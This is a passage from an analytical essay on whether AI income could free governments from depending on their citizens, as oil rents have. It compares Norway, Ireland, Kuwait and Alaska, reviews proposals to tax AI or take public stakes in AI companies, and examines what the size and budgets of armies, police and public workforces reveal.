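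Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw concessions they made out of fear, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones may make revolt hopeless. This is a reasonable answer, but on this view the outcome depends on who controls the security forces as well as where the money comes from. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He gives more weight to greater equality, the need for mass armies and the growing value of educated workers. On that account AI is more threatening, because it could reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers.

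*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more optimistically that AI-driven growth would enlarge the tax base and pay for better schools, health care and roads without higher tax rates. That may well happen in a democracy where voters demand it. But governments do not always provide the services they can afford. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, could have afforded more clinics than it provided.

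The claim about votes, courts and custom is weakest when applied to established democracies. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies beforehand avoided this. Norway is the best-known example, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway was, and that competition between states eventually wears down institutions that are no longer useful.

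Drago and Laine use the change from bronze to iron as their historical example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. They take this to mean that societies adopt whatever arrangements the technology of the day rewards. But changes like these took centuries, and parliaments can pass many laws in that time.

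Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that laws protect people partly because other people interpret and enforce them, and that officials, judges and soldiers can refuse an order they think is wrong. Norway's oil replaced some taxes, but people still ran its courts, ministries and army. If AI took over those jobs as well, Norway's success with oil would be a much weaker precedent.

### How AI differs from oil

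| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed in the ground | Data centers can go wherever there is power and a supply of chips |
| Mobility of profits | A company cannot take the oilfield with it | Owners can move patents and software to another country on paper |
| Number of firms | Many producers worldwide, but often one state company in each country | A few developers and chip designers that serve the whole world |
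| Skills | A few specialists, often foreign | A few specialists, and perhaps fewer if AI does more of its own research |
| Prices | Rise and fall with the world market | Fall quickly for any given level of ability |
| Owner of the rent | Usually the government, which owns the minerals | Private shareholders, unless the government taxes them or owns shares |

Oil companies need access to oil that a country already has. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as the source of the resource, and sell it as something any country can grow. A government that wants AI therefore has to attract a seller, while one with an oilfield can wait for a better offer. The paper warns that countries buying "sovereign" AI systems could still become as vulnerable to foreign companies as oil producers once were.

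AI profits can also leave a country more easily than an oilfield can. Any bargain like the one Bates and Lien described would therefore favor a handful of company owners over most citizens.

AI prices also behave differently from oil prices. When oil became cheap in the 1980s, Gulf governments had to take more interest in private employers. Drago and Laine argue that AI would not create such pressure because it cannot run out, so a state living on it would have little reason to diversify. But competition could push AI prices close to cost, which would leave the government little rent to tax even if the technology lasts forever. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites an estimate that the price of a token, the small unit of text in which companies bill for AI, has fallen roughly 200-fold a year.

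### Depending on a few companies

A government that received much of its revenue from a few AI companies would find it hard to act against them. The World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* (2026) describes how AI companies already influence governments. The number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. Because changing suppliers is expensive, officials may worry about losing a company even if it never threatens to leave. Officials may also rely on the companies to explain the technology they are trying to regulate.

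Governments have strong powers, including export controls, procurement rules and control over access to their markets. Carvalho thinks the balance of power could still shift far enough for AI companies to stage the equivalent of a strike against a country by cutting off its access to their AI, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Philip II's Genoese bankers had a milder form of this power.

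Countries that import AI would have less to bargain with. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country, such as Britain, that pays foreign owners AI license fees worth about an eighth of its output. Corporate tax largely misses this money because companies deduct the fees before their profit is taxed. If a British insurer earns £100 million before paying an £80 million fee, Britain can tax only the remaining £20 million as profit. In the model, the foreign owners end up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the fees grow to a quarter of output or more, the owners' share approaches 100 percent.

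These results come from a simulation and depend on AI suppliers being able to keep charging high prices. A possible remedy, based on the model, is to tax the suppliers' sales inside the country or the fee as it crosses the border. Building a national AI industry is a more expensive remedy. The World Bank warns that a country with its own data centers may still need foreign chips and software, and that small countries can't match the scale of the leading companies.

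An importing government would therefore not become a rentier state. It would still need its citizens' taxes while their wages shrank, and it would need foreign suppliers to keep its services running. It could recover some of the rent by owning shares. Norway's oil fund, for example, already holds stock in Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large listed companies.

### Ireland's corporate taxes

Ireland is the closest existing example of a democracy funded partly by taxes on the profits of a few technology and drug companies. Its corporation tax revenue rose from under €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding Apple's one-off payment of back taxes. The 2024 amount was about 29 percent of the roughly €97 billion the government collected in taxes, not counting social insurance. Since the ten largest payers contribute more than half of corporation tax, they provide at least 14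 percent of all tax revenue.

Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. As a rule of thumb, they expect the intelligence curse to be taking hold when a country's revenue looks less like that and more like Norway's, about 30 percent of which comes from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, at 75 percent. At 30 percent, the rule gives false alarms. Ireland is already close to that figure, yet it holds free elections, its courts are independent, and opposition parties can win. In 2020 Sinn Féin, which had never governed the republic, received more first-preference votes than any other party.

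Ireland's dependence on these companies has affected its policy towards them. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The government went to court alongside Apple to avoid receiving the money, and lost in 2024. Ministers argued that they were defending the country's right to set its own taxes, but they also had an interest in reassuring other multinationals. The government has since begun putting some of the corporate tax revenue into two long-term funds, because a few decisions by American companies could eliminate that revenue.

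The comparison is much less useful for judging what happens when a state stops needing its people. Irish income tax and value-added tax together brought in about twice as much as corporation tax in 2024, and foreign multinationals employ hundreds of thousands of people there. If Irish workers stopped work, the government would lose most of its revenue within months. The boom in corporate tax is also only about a decade old, and the effects of revenue on democracy may take longer to appear. Like Norway, Ireland was a settled democracy before the money came.

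### What AI pays governments so far

Governments could receive AI income in several ways, but most raise little or nothing so far. Profit taxes are the main one that could in principle raise more, but Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Past losses can also reduce a company's tax for years after it becomes profitable, because American law lets them offset up to 80 percent of later taxable income. A developer that lost $40 billion and then made $40 billion would owe tax on only $8 billion. At the 21 percent rate, it would pay $1.7 billion instead of $8.4 billion.

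The companies that supply AI's chips and data centers make large profits, but several pay little tax on those profits. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon, 2.4 percent for Microsoft, 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet. Those four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of this tax is only postponed, because a company that deducts the full cost of a server at once has nothing left to deduct later. Ramzanali concludes that AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has contributed, once decades of government research are included. That calculation leaves out the income tax that AI companies' well-paid employees owe.

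| Channel | Status in late 2026 | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Profit taxes | In force | No federal income tax from three leading developers, and low rates from several large suppliers |
| Token taxes | Proposals and a bill in Congress | Nothing yet |
| Public fund of AI shares | A bill in Congress | Nothing yet |
| Government equity stakes | The US owns 10 percent of Intel | Possible gains on the shares, but little regular income |
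| Share of chip sales to China | The US takes 25 percent of H200 sales | Very little, because few chips have reached China |

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI. Under the version that Irwin and colleagues propose, a 10 percent rate would add 10 cents to a customer's $1 bill. The company that runs the computers would check the bill, and the money would go to the country where the customer used the AI. A percentage adjusts as prices change, whereas a fixed charge per token would soon be too small to matter or too large to bear. Taxing AI where the customer uses it also answers critics who say that a tax on domestic providers would favor foreign ones. But the plan exempts services that businesses buy from each other. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax, even though the government would lose the taxes on those workers' wages.

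A bill by Representative Greg Casar would tax AI tokens and spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Most proposals for taxing AI are still short on detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Virginia has gone further than most governments. Its lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centers' use of electricity, which Faivre and Cen say is apparently the first in the United States.

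The US government's stake in Intel shows that a state can acquire shares without a new tax. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, Intel gave the government a 10 percent stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, and court documents suggest that it had little choice. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the Treasury may have to sell shares to get any cash. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that the government might take stakes in AI developers next, and Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reported in December that it might take one in Nvidia.

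Of these channels, the government's share of chip sales most resembles oil money, because it comes from foreign buyers and few Americans do the work that produces it. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) recounts how President Trump personally negotiated the share with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump asked for half of the proceeds from the H200, a powerful AI chip, Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25 percent. Philip II could likewise spend silver from the Americas without asking the Cortes.

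The sums are tiny so far. In July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia shipped some in August but still expected no data center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). The government has licensed almost 580,000 of the chips (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*). If Nvidia sold them all at an assumed $30,000 each, the government's 25% share would be about $4.4 billion, less than 0.1% of federal revenue.

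Nobody publishes a figure for total AI rents, and at present most of them probably go to chip companies. Developers that lose money earn no rent, however high their sales, but investors expect that to change. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites an estimate that a half stake in the largest AI companies would be worth $7 trillion, implying a total of $14 trillion. That valuation reflects all the profits investors hope for, including normal returns and income from advertising and older software, so AI rents are only part of it.

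### Sharing AI wealth through the state

If AI rents did become large, a government could tax them and pay the money to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give people an income that didn't depend on employers, but would make them more dependent on a state that needed them less than before. Someone who earns $60,000 and pays $15,000 in tax can deprive the government of that $15,000 by stopping work. If she lived on a $60,000 benefit instead, she would have no such leverage, and the government could save $60,000 by cutting her off.

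Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares, illustrates the dilemma. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes plans for dividend payments to the public and money for housing. Paying 340 million people the amount in the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) would cost about $4 trillion a year, more than half of the fund's $7 trillion stake. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, everyone would get about $69 a month, so the shares would have to become far more valuable before people could live on the payments.

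The fund would also give the state a say in running the companies. Reason reports that the fund's commissioners would send representatives to each company's board, who could use their votes only for purposes such as worker welfare, public safety and fair competition. No more than four commissioners could come from one party. Supporters see public control as an advantage. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, summarizes an argument by Bearer-Friend and Polcz that a share tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than a deal like Intel's. That comparison is probably right. But if a later government captured the commission, much as the Spanish Crown captured the millones commission, that government would control both the country's main source of wealth and its citizens' income.

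Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans could not withhold state income tax in protest because they pay none. They could still vote, and the size of the dividend has been a major issue in state elections ever since. This suggests that people who depend on the state can protect their income by voting as long as elections work, but that without taxes to withhold, they have one less way to resist a government that undermines elections.

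A government could instead give people AI shares in their own names. People could sell the shares or borrow against them, and their dividends would not depend on a vote every year. But a state that no longer needed its citizens could still take the shares, as Philip II seized merchants' silver. Leaving the wealth with the companies would be no safer for people without jobs, who would depend on the owners' charity.

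Drago and Laine distrust any arrangement that leaves people comfortable but powerless, so they would rather develop AI that makes people's own work more valuable. This would preserve some of the leverage that a dividend cannot replace, but only while people working with AI can do something that employers could not get more cheaply from AI alone.

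## What do the size and budget of security forces show?

A government funded by AI profits would still need people to enforce its orders, and at present those people are soldiers and police officers, who can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or let others do so. The size and budgets of these forces might show that governments need fewer soldiers and police, but they also change for many other reasons.

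### When forces stop obeying

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. On October 9 that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen stood by without firing. The country's leader lost his post nine days later.

*Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) treats this kind of inaction as a form of defection and finds that widespread defection makes a nonviolent campaign much more likely to succeed. According to *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025), nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common when the campaign is violent.

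Rulers try to prevent disloyalty by "coup-proofing," for example by setting up rival forces that watch one another. Yet *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) finds that forces are more likely to defect under rulers who used many such methods. This may be because the methods breed resentment, or because rulers adopt them when they already have reason to distrust their soldiers. A large and elaborate security sector can therefore be a sign that a government is weak.

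### Mass armies, votes and taxes

If soldiers can refuse to fight, a ruler who needs millions of them may have to offer something in return. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to find out when rulers needed so many. These are averages for years in which the countries were at war:

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
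|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the increase in army size mainly to railways. Earlier armies took food from the land they crossed or hauled it by wagon, so a force of a million would soon have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that, wartime forces were on average 2 million larger and included an extra 2.1 percent of the population. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, did not produce a comparable increase across the great powers.

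Mobilization fell back to roughly its old level after about 1970, when cruise missiles and other precise weapons let armies strike from a distance. This half of the argument is weaker, because the great powers have fought few wars since then and nuclear weapons gave them another reason to avoid large ones.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a theory of how mass armies helped spread the vote. A rich elite can conscript people but cannot easily make them fight hard. It can promise them money after the war, but it will be tempted to break that promise once peace comes. Giving them the vote is more credible because they can then use it to secure the money themselves.

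A simplified version with invented numbers shows when the elite would choose this. Suppose the soldiers want a payment of 10 from the elite, and there is a 20 percent chance of another war. If the elite breaks its promise, the soldiers will not fight next time.

- If defeat would cost the elite less than 10, it offers nothing.
- If defeat would cost more than 50, it keeps its promise after the war, because a 20 percent chance of losing more than 50 is worse than paying 10. The soldiers believe the promise and the elite keeps political control.
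- If defeat would cost between 10 and 50, the elite needs the soldiers but they have no reason to trust it, so it has to offer the vote.

The theory therefore predicts that democracy is most likely under an intermediate threat. Ticchi and Vindigni use it to explain why Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain gradually extended the vote. They also point out that many countries introduced universal suffrage around the end of the First World War. Their list includes Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which stayed neutral. These countries had reason to fear an attack, so they do not refute the theory, but their elites did not owe soldiers anything for fighting in the war.

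An elite at war might also share power to win support for military spending. *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) argues that poorer citizens pay less of the tax bill for weapons and so are more willing to fund them. An elite that lets these citizens decide on military spending can gain an advantage over its rivals. On this account, the elite needs their votes for rearmament more than their willingness to fight.

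The evidence on taxes is more systematic. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage compiled top income tax rates in 20 countries since 1800. Mass mobilization for war was associated with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher, whereas giving all men the vote had no clear effect. They found the same pattern for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). In Britain, a person with an income of £50,000 paid 8 percent of it in tax in 1913 and 51 percent in 1918. For someone on £100, the share rose from 5 to 10 percent.

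Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to ideas of fairness. If the state conscripts poor men's lives, people think it should also "conscript" rich men's wealth. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel suggests that bargaining power may explain the same events. Railways had made young men unusually valuable as soldiers, and most of them came from ordinary families.

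Hemel's explanation is closer to the idea that states depend on their citizens, but neither explanation fits all the evidence. He notes that the top American tax rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent as more troops went to Vietnam. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

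Soldiers may have gained most where they or their families could already vote. Scheve and Stasavage used two methods to estimate how much mobilization raised the top rate. One gave 24 points in countries with competitive elections and only 1 point elsewhere. The other gave 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The number of democracies rose sharply in the three decades after 1970, even though mass armies disappeared, while top tax rates fell in most rich countries. The spread of democracy suggests that people did not keep the vote only because governments needed them as soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni's theory allows for democracy outlasting mass armies, since it explains why elites give up power and treats the transfer as permanent. But governments after 1970 still needed workers, taxpayers and police, so the period cannot show what would happen if they needed none of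 them.

### Counting soldiers and police

The usual source for the size of armed forces is *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. The following figures, for about 2025, are rounded and count only people on active duty:

| Country | Active personnel | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1.3 million | 49 |
| Israel | 170,000 | 17 |
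| South Korea | 450,000 | 9 |
| United States | 1.3 million | 4 |
| Finland | 24,000 | 4 |
| China | 2.0 million | 1.4 |
| India | 1.5 million | 1.0 |

These ratios are a poor guide to how much power people have over their rulers. North Korea needs a far larger share of its people as soldiers than Finland does, but it represses them, as East Germany did, instead of giving them a say.

The World Bank republishes the IISS figures but adds paramilitary forces that could support or replace the regular army. This raises China's total from 2.0 million to 2.5 million, mainly because of the People's Armed Police, which handles unrest at home. Anyone who switches between the two sources could mistake this difference in definition for a buildup.

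The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects figures from national governments on the number of police officers per 100,000 people. Finland has around 140, and the European Union average is about 340. Finland's low figure probably reflects willing obedience of the kind Levi describes, rather than machines replacing officers. Police numbers can therefore be low where the state depends most on cooperation.

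Some academic datasets record who serves in security forces and whom those forces obey. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) covers 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, including how each is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* estimates which ethnic groups fill the officer corps and the ranks of Middle Eastern armies. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) catalogs instances of disloyalty. These datasets are more informative than headcounts, but all end too early to capture any effect of recent AI.

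### Why the personnel share falls

The personnel share is the percentage of military or police spending that goes to pay and pensions. NATO divides its members' military spending into personnel, equipment, infrastructure and other costs. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) that the average member spent almost 60 percent of its military budget on personnel in 2014 and 35 percent in 2025, while the share spent on equipment rose from 13 to nearly 32 percent.

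This looks like the replacement of soldiers by machines, but rearmament can produce the same figures. Suppose a country spends 100 on its forces, 50 of it on personnel. The budget then grows to 150, with 55 for personnel. The personnel share has fallen from 50 to 37 percent although the country has replaced nobody. The next table compares this with two cases in which it did replace people:

| | Before | Rearmament | Replacement by machines | Fewer, better-paid specialists |
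|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Spending on personnel | 50 | 55 | 37 | 50 |
| Average pay | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Doubled |
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 1,100 | 740 | 500 |
| **Personnel share** | **50%** | **37%** | **37%** | **50%** |

The share is the same whether the army grows by a tenth or shrinks by a quarter, and it does not change when half the soldiers leave and the rest earn twice as much. Researchers should therefore always read it alongside the headcount and the total budget.

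NATO's recent figures mostly resemble the rearmament column. CSIS puts the real increase in spending by European members and Canada at 33 percent between 2014 and 2022 and a further 54 percent by 2025, so their budgets roughly doubled. If their personnel share followed the NATO average, their spending on people changed as follows:

Personnel spending in 2025 ÷ personnel spending in 2014 ≈ 2.05 × 35 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.2

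They were therefore spending about a fifth more on people, after inflation, while the personnel share fell by 25 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because the average gives small countries the same weight as large ones and includes the United States. Policy also pushed the share down. In 2014 the allies agreed on a goal of spending at least 20 percent of their budgets on equipment, and by 2025 only Belgium, Albania and Estonia fell short, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

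NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that core defence spending by European members and Canada rose by nearly 20 percent in 2025. It should grow by another 11 percent in 2026, from $571 billion to $634 billion, according to Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026). With spending growing this fast, the share that goes to personnel could keep falling for years even if all these countries were recruiting.

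Pensions distort the share in the other direction. NATO counts the pensions of retired soldiers and civilian staff as military spending. A country that halved its army would go on paying the people who had retired, so its personnel share would fall more slowly than its need for soldiers.

### Conscripts, contractors and reserves

Headcounts can also mislead, because a force can shrink while the state still depends on its recruits. South Korea's forces fell from about 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025 because fewer young men were reaching military age. As in an aging workforce, this shortage makes each remaining recruit harder to replace, at least until the army can use machines instead.

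Ending conscription also reduces headcount, but it often raises the cost of each soldier. Suppose an army replaces 10,000 conscripts, each paid $2,000 a year, with 4,000 volunteers, each paid $30,000. Its wage bill rises from $20 million to $120 million although it employs 60 percent fewer people. Conscription is in effect a tax that people pay by working for less than they could earn elsewhere, and this tax does not appear in the military budget. Volunteers can refuse to serve more easily than conscripts, by not enlisting or by leaving when their contracts end. But most families no longer supply the state with soldiers.

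Some governments have recently brought back or expanded conscription. Denmark extended its draft to women in 2025, and Croatia reintroduced compulsory military training in 2026. This suggests that rearming governments still want more people as well as more equipment.

A military that hires contractors can appear to need fewer people than it does. In January 2021 the United States had 2,500 soldiers in Afghanistan and more than 18,000 contractors, who cooked, guarded bases and repaired aircraft. A count of soldiers would have missed most of the people the operation relied on. Militaries usually budget contractors' wages as payments for services, so hiring them also lowers the share of spending recorded as personnel costs.

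Active headcount is misleading for countries that plan to mobilize reserves. Finland has about 24,000 people on active duty but would field 280,000 in a war. The wartime figure better measures how many citizens the country needs, and it hardly changes from year to year.

Governments can also keep armed groups outside the official count. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013) introduced a database of pro-government militias, some semi-official and others with only informal links to the state. Where a government keeps part of its budget secret, as Russia does, outsiders cannot calculate a reliable personnel share. A sudden fall in the published share might only mean that officials had moved soldiers' pay to a classified line.

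### Hiring foreigners

Rulers used foreign soldiers in place of their own people long before they had machines. Onorato and colleagues report that about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers in the seventeenth century were foreigners, and that foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Sweden's forces in 1632 equaled 19 percent of its population, the highest figure in the dataset, largely because so many of the soldiers were not Swedes.

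Hired soldiers can take the place of citizens in the army, but a ruler has to pay them. The Dutch government paid its hired soldiers largely out of taxes, so it still needed its citizens' money. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid depending on citizens for either soldiers or taxes. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates was forming a battalion of foreign troops, many of them Colombians, whose possible tasks included putting down revolts.

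Bahrain used foreigners against its own people in 2011. Most Bahrainis are Shia Muslims, but the Sunni ruling family had long recruited Sunnis for its security forces, including many from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. These forces stayed loyal when mass protests began. About 1,500 Saudi soldiers and Emirati police arrived to support the government, which then cleared the protesters' camp. In Tunisia, where the army consisted largely of conscripts, soldiers did not save the president, who fled after a month of protests. The two countries differed in many other ways, including Bahrain's religious divide and rich neighbors, but the contrast fits the idea that soldiers are less willing to act against people like themselves.

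Private forces can also turn on the ruler who relies on them. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that had fought for the government in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow before its leader called off the mutiny. Foreign disloyalty doesn't explain the mutiny, since most of the fighters were Russians. A ruler who buys force from a company depends on whoever commands that company. A government that bought its armed robots and their software from one supplier could depend on that supplier in the same way.

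### What have drones and AI changed?

Drones can remove people from where a weapon is used but still need many people elsewhere. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and video analysts, to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Smaller drones need far fewer. In Ukraine, crews of a few soldiers attack tanks with drones that cost hundreds of dollars. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault that used only flying drones and ground robots, which people operated remotely.

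Ukraine still had about 880,000 people in its forces in January 2025, after almost three years of war in which drones had become one of the main weapons on both sides. It continued to conscript men, and a shortage of infantry was among its most serious problems. This suggests that drones have so far changed how soldiers fight more than they have reduced the number a country needs in a major war.

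AI has saved more labor in command. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 on exercises in which an American army corps used the Maven software system to find and choose targets. With about 20 people, the corps performed about as well as the best American targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might question a target. The corps still needed thousands of others to move, supply and fire its weapons.

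Police forces have begun to save labor too. The police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 and in thousands of cases have not needed to send an officer. In 2023 Iran's police said they would use cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf law and send them warnings by text message. Cameras can replace officers who patrol the street, though not yet those who make arrests. A ruler who uses them no longer has to worry that a patrol officer might ignore an offense.

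### Forces used abroad and at home

Repressing a population and fighting a foreign enemy require different kinds of force, so statistics should separate them. Onorato and colleagues counted only troops meant for use against foreign enemies and left out police. Their evidence that missiles reduced the need for soldiers therefore does not show that governments need fewer people to control their own populations. A government can destroy a foreign airfield with missiles from 1,000 kilometers away, but it cannot use them to clear a square in its capital without killing people and wrecking the city.

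Either need could fall without the other. A government might automate its army and still depend on police officers drawn from the population, who could refuse to act against a protest. Or it might need a large army for a foreign war while relying mostly on cameras and software for control at home. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the technology used for domestic control, because AI that predicted unrest could let a government stop a protest before many people had joined it. Fewer officers would then have to decide whether to act against a protest, as the forces in Leipzig had to.

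Useful statistics would separately report personnel for use abroad, personnel for use at home, and forces that do both, such as France's gendarmerie or the American National Guard. Studies of repression should count the last group as domestic, wherever it appears in the budget.

### Better measures

The number of people that a government needs for a given amount of force would be more informative than the number it employs:

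People per unit of force = everyone needed to do a task ÷ amount of the task done

A count of the people needed for a security task, such as keeping a drone in the air for a day, guarding 100 kilometers of border or policing a demonstration of 10,000 people, should include contractors, mechanics and analysts. Suppose an air force uses 1,680 people to keep ten drones flying, 168 for each drone. Better software then cuts the requirement to 42 per drone, and the air force keeps all its staff and flies 40 drones. Headcount has not changed, but the government could now do without three-quarters of these people and still fly ten drones. Armies already estimate crew requirements when they buy equipment, and outside researchers could compare those estimates over time.

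A second measure would count the people who can refuse an order. Suppose an operation needs the active cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 percent. With only three people, the chance is 73 percent. Soldiers watch one another, however, and tend to obey or refuse together. A commander can also often replace a soldier who refuses, so the count should include only people whom the government could not replace in time.

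Some of those people may belong to small, highly skilled groups. In 2023 hundreds of Israeli air force reservists, including pilots, threatened to stop reporting for duty over a plan to weaken the country's courts. After these threats, mass protests and a general strike, the prime minister paused the plan in March, but he resumed part of it in July. The reservists were a tiny fraction of Israel's forces, but training replacements for the pilots would have taken years. If the air force had been able to fly the same missions with autonomous aircraft, the threat would have given the reservists much less leverage, even if all of them were still on the payroll.

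## Is public employment a sign that rulers need people?

Most governments employ many more people in offices, schools and hospitals than in their armies and police forces. A large public workforce may mean that the state cannot run without people who could object to an order, leak it or strike. In January 2019, five weeks into a shutdown that had left many US federal employees unpaid, about ten air traffic controllers stayed home, and flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time. This added greatly to the pressure President Trump was already under, and later that day he agreed to reopen the government.

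A large public workforce may also mean that the state has money to hand out. Beblawi wrote that any Gulf citizen could reasonably hope for a government job and usually got one, so only socialist countries had as many state employees. These civil servants were not very productive and usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. A ruler would lose little output if such employees stopped working.

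### Citizens on the state payroll

Arab Times (2026) reports that 395,300 Kuwaitis work for the government and 67,200 for private firms. The table compares Kuwait with its neighbors and with rich democracies. The figures for Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rough, because they depend on whether soldiers and state company workers count as public employees.

| | Share working for the state | Out of |
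|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 80% | Citizens in the workforce |
| Qatar | About 80% | Employed citizens |
| United Arab Emirates | More than half | Employed citizens |
| Saudi Arabia | About half | Employed citizens |
| OECD average | 18% | All workers |
| Norway | 30% | All workers |
| Japan | 5% | All workers |

The Gulf figures leave out foreigners, who do most of the work there. Citizens in government jobs make up only about 13 percent of Kuwait's roughly 3.1 million workers. That is below the OECD average for public employment, although it excludes the foreigners the government employs. The 80 percent figure is therefore good evidence of how Kuwaitis earn a living, but not of how much labor their state uses.

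Three international datasets cover public employment. The World Bank's Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators draw mainly on household surveys and cover about 200 economies, with estimates of public employment, pay and the government's wage bill. The International Labour Organization (ILO) counts employees of state-owned companies as public, while the OECD's main series leaves them out, so train drivers on a national railway may be public employees in the ILO data but not in the OECD's. Neither includes people who do public work for private employers. Japan's low share of public employment partly reflects its many private hospitals, where public insurance pays for patients' treatment.

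The World Bank also estimates how much more the state pays than private employers do:

Public pay premium = 100 × (public pay ÷ private pay of similar workers − 1)

Estimates of the public-sector wage premium usually compare workers of the same sex, age and education. The IMF puts Kuwait's premium at 40 to 60 percent, so a Kuwaiti who could earn 1,000 dinars a month in a private firm would get 1,400 to 1,600 from the government. Government jobs also offer shorter hours and more security. Private firms have to match that offer to hire Kuwaitis, and they mostly hire foreigners instead. According to GLMM, a research program on Gulf migration, 73,001 of the 1.73 million private-sector workers in early 2025 were Kuwaiti, or about 4 percent. With so few citizens in private jobs, the premium is hard to estimate precisely.

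Kuwait's public wage bill exceeds 31 percent of GDP, more than five times the government's revenue from everything except oil and investments. The IMF warns that it could reach 45 percent by 2050 if hiring continues at the current pace. But in 2024 Kuwaitis filled more new jobs in private firms than in government for the first time in a decade.

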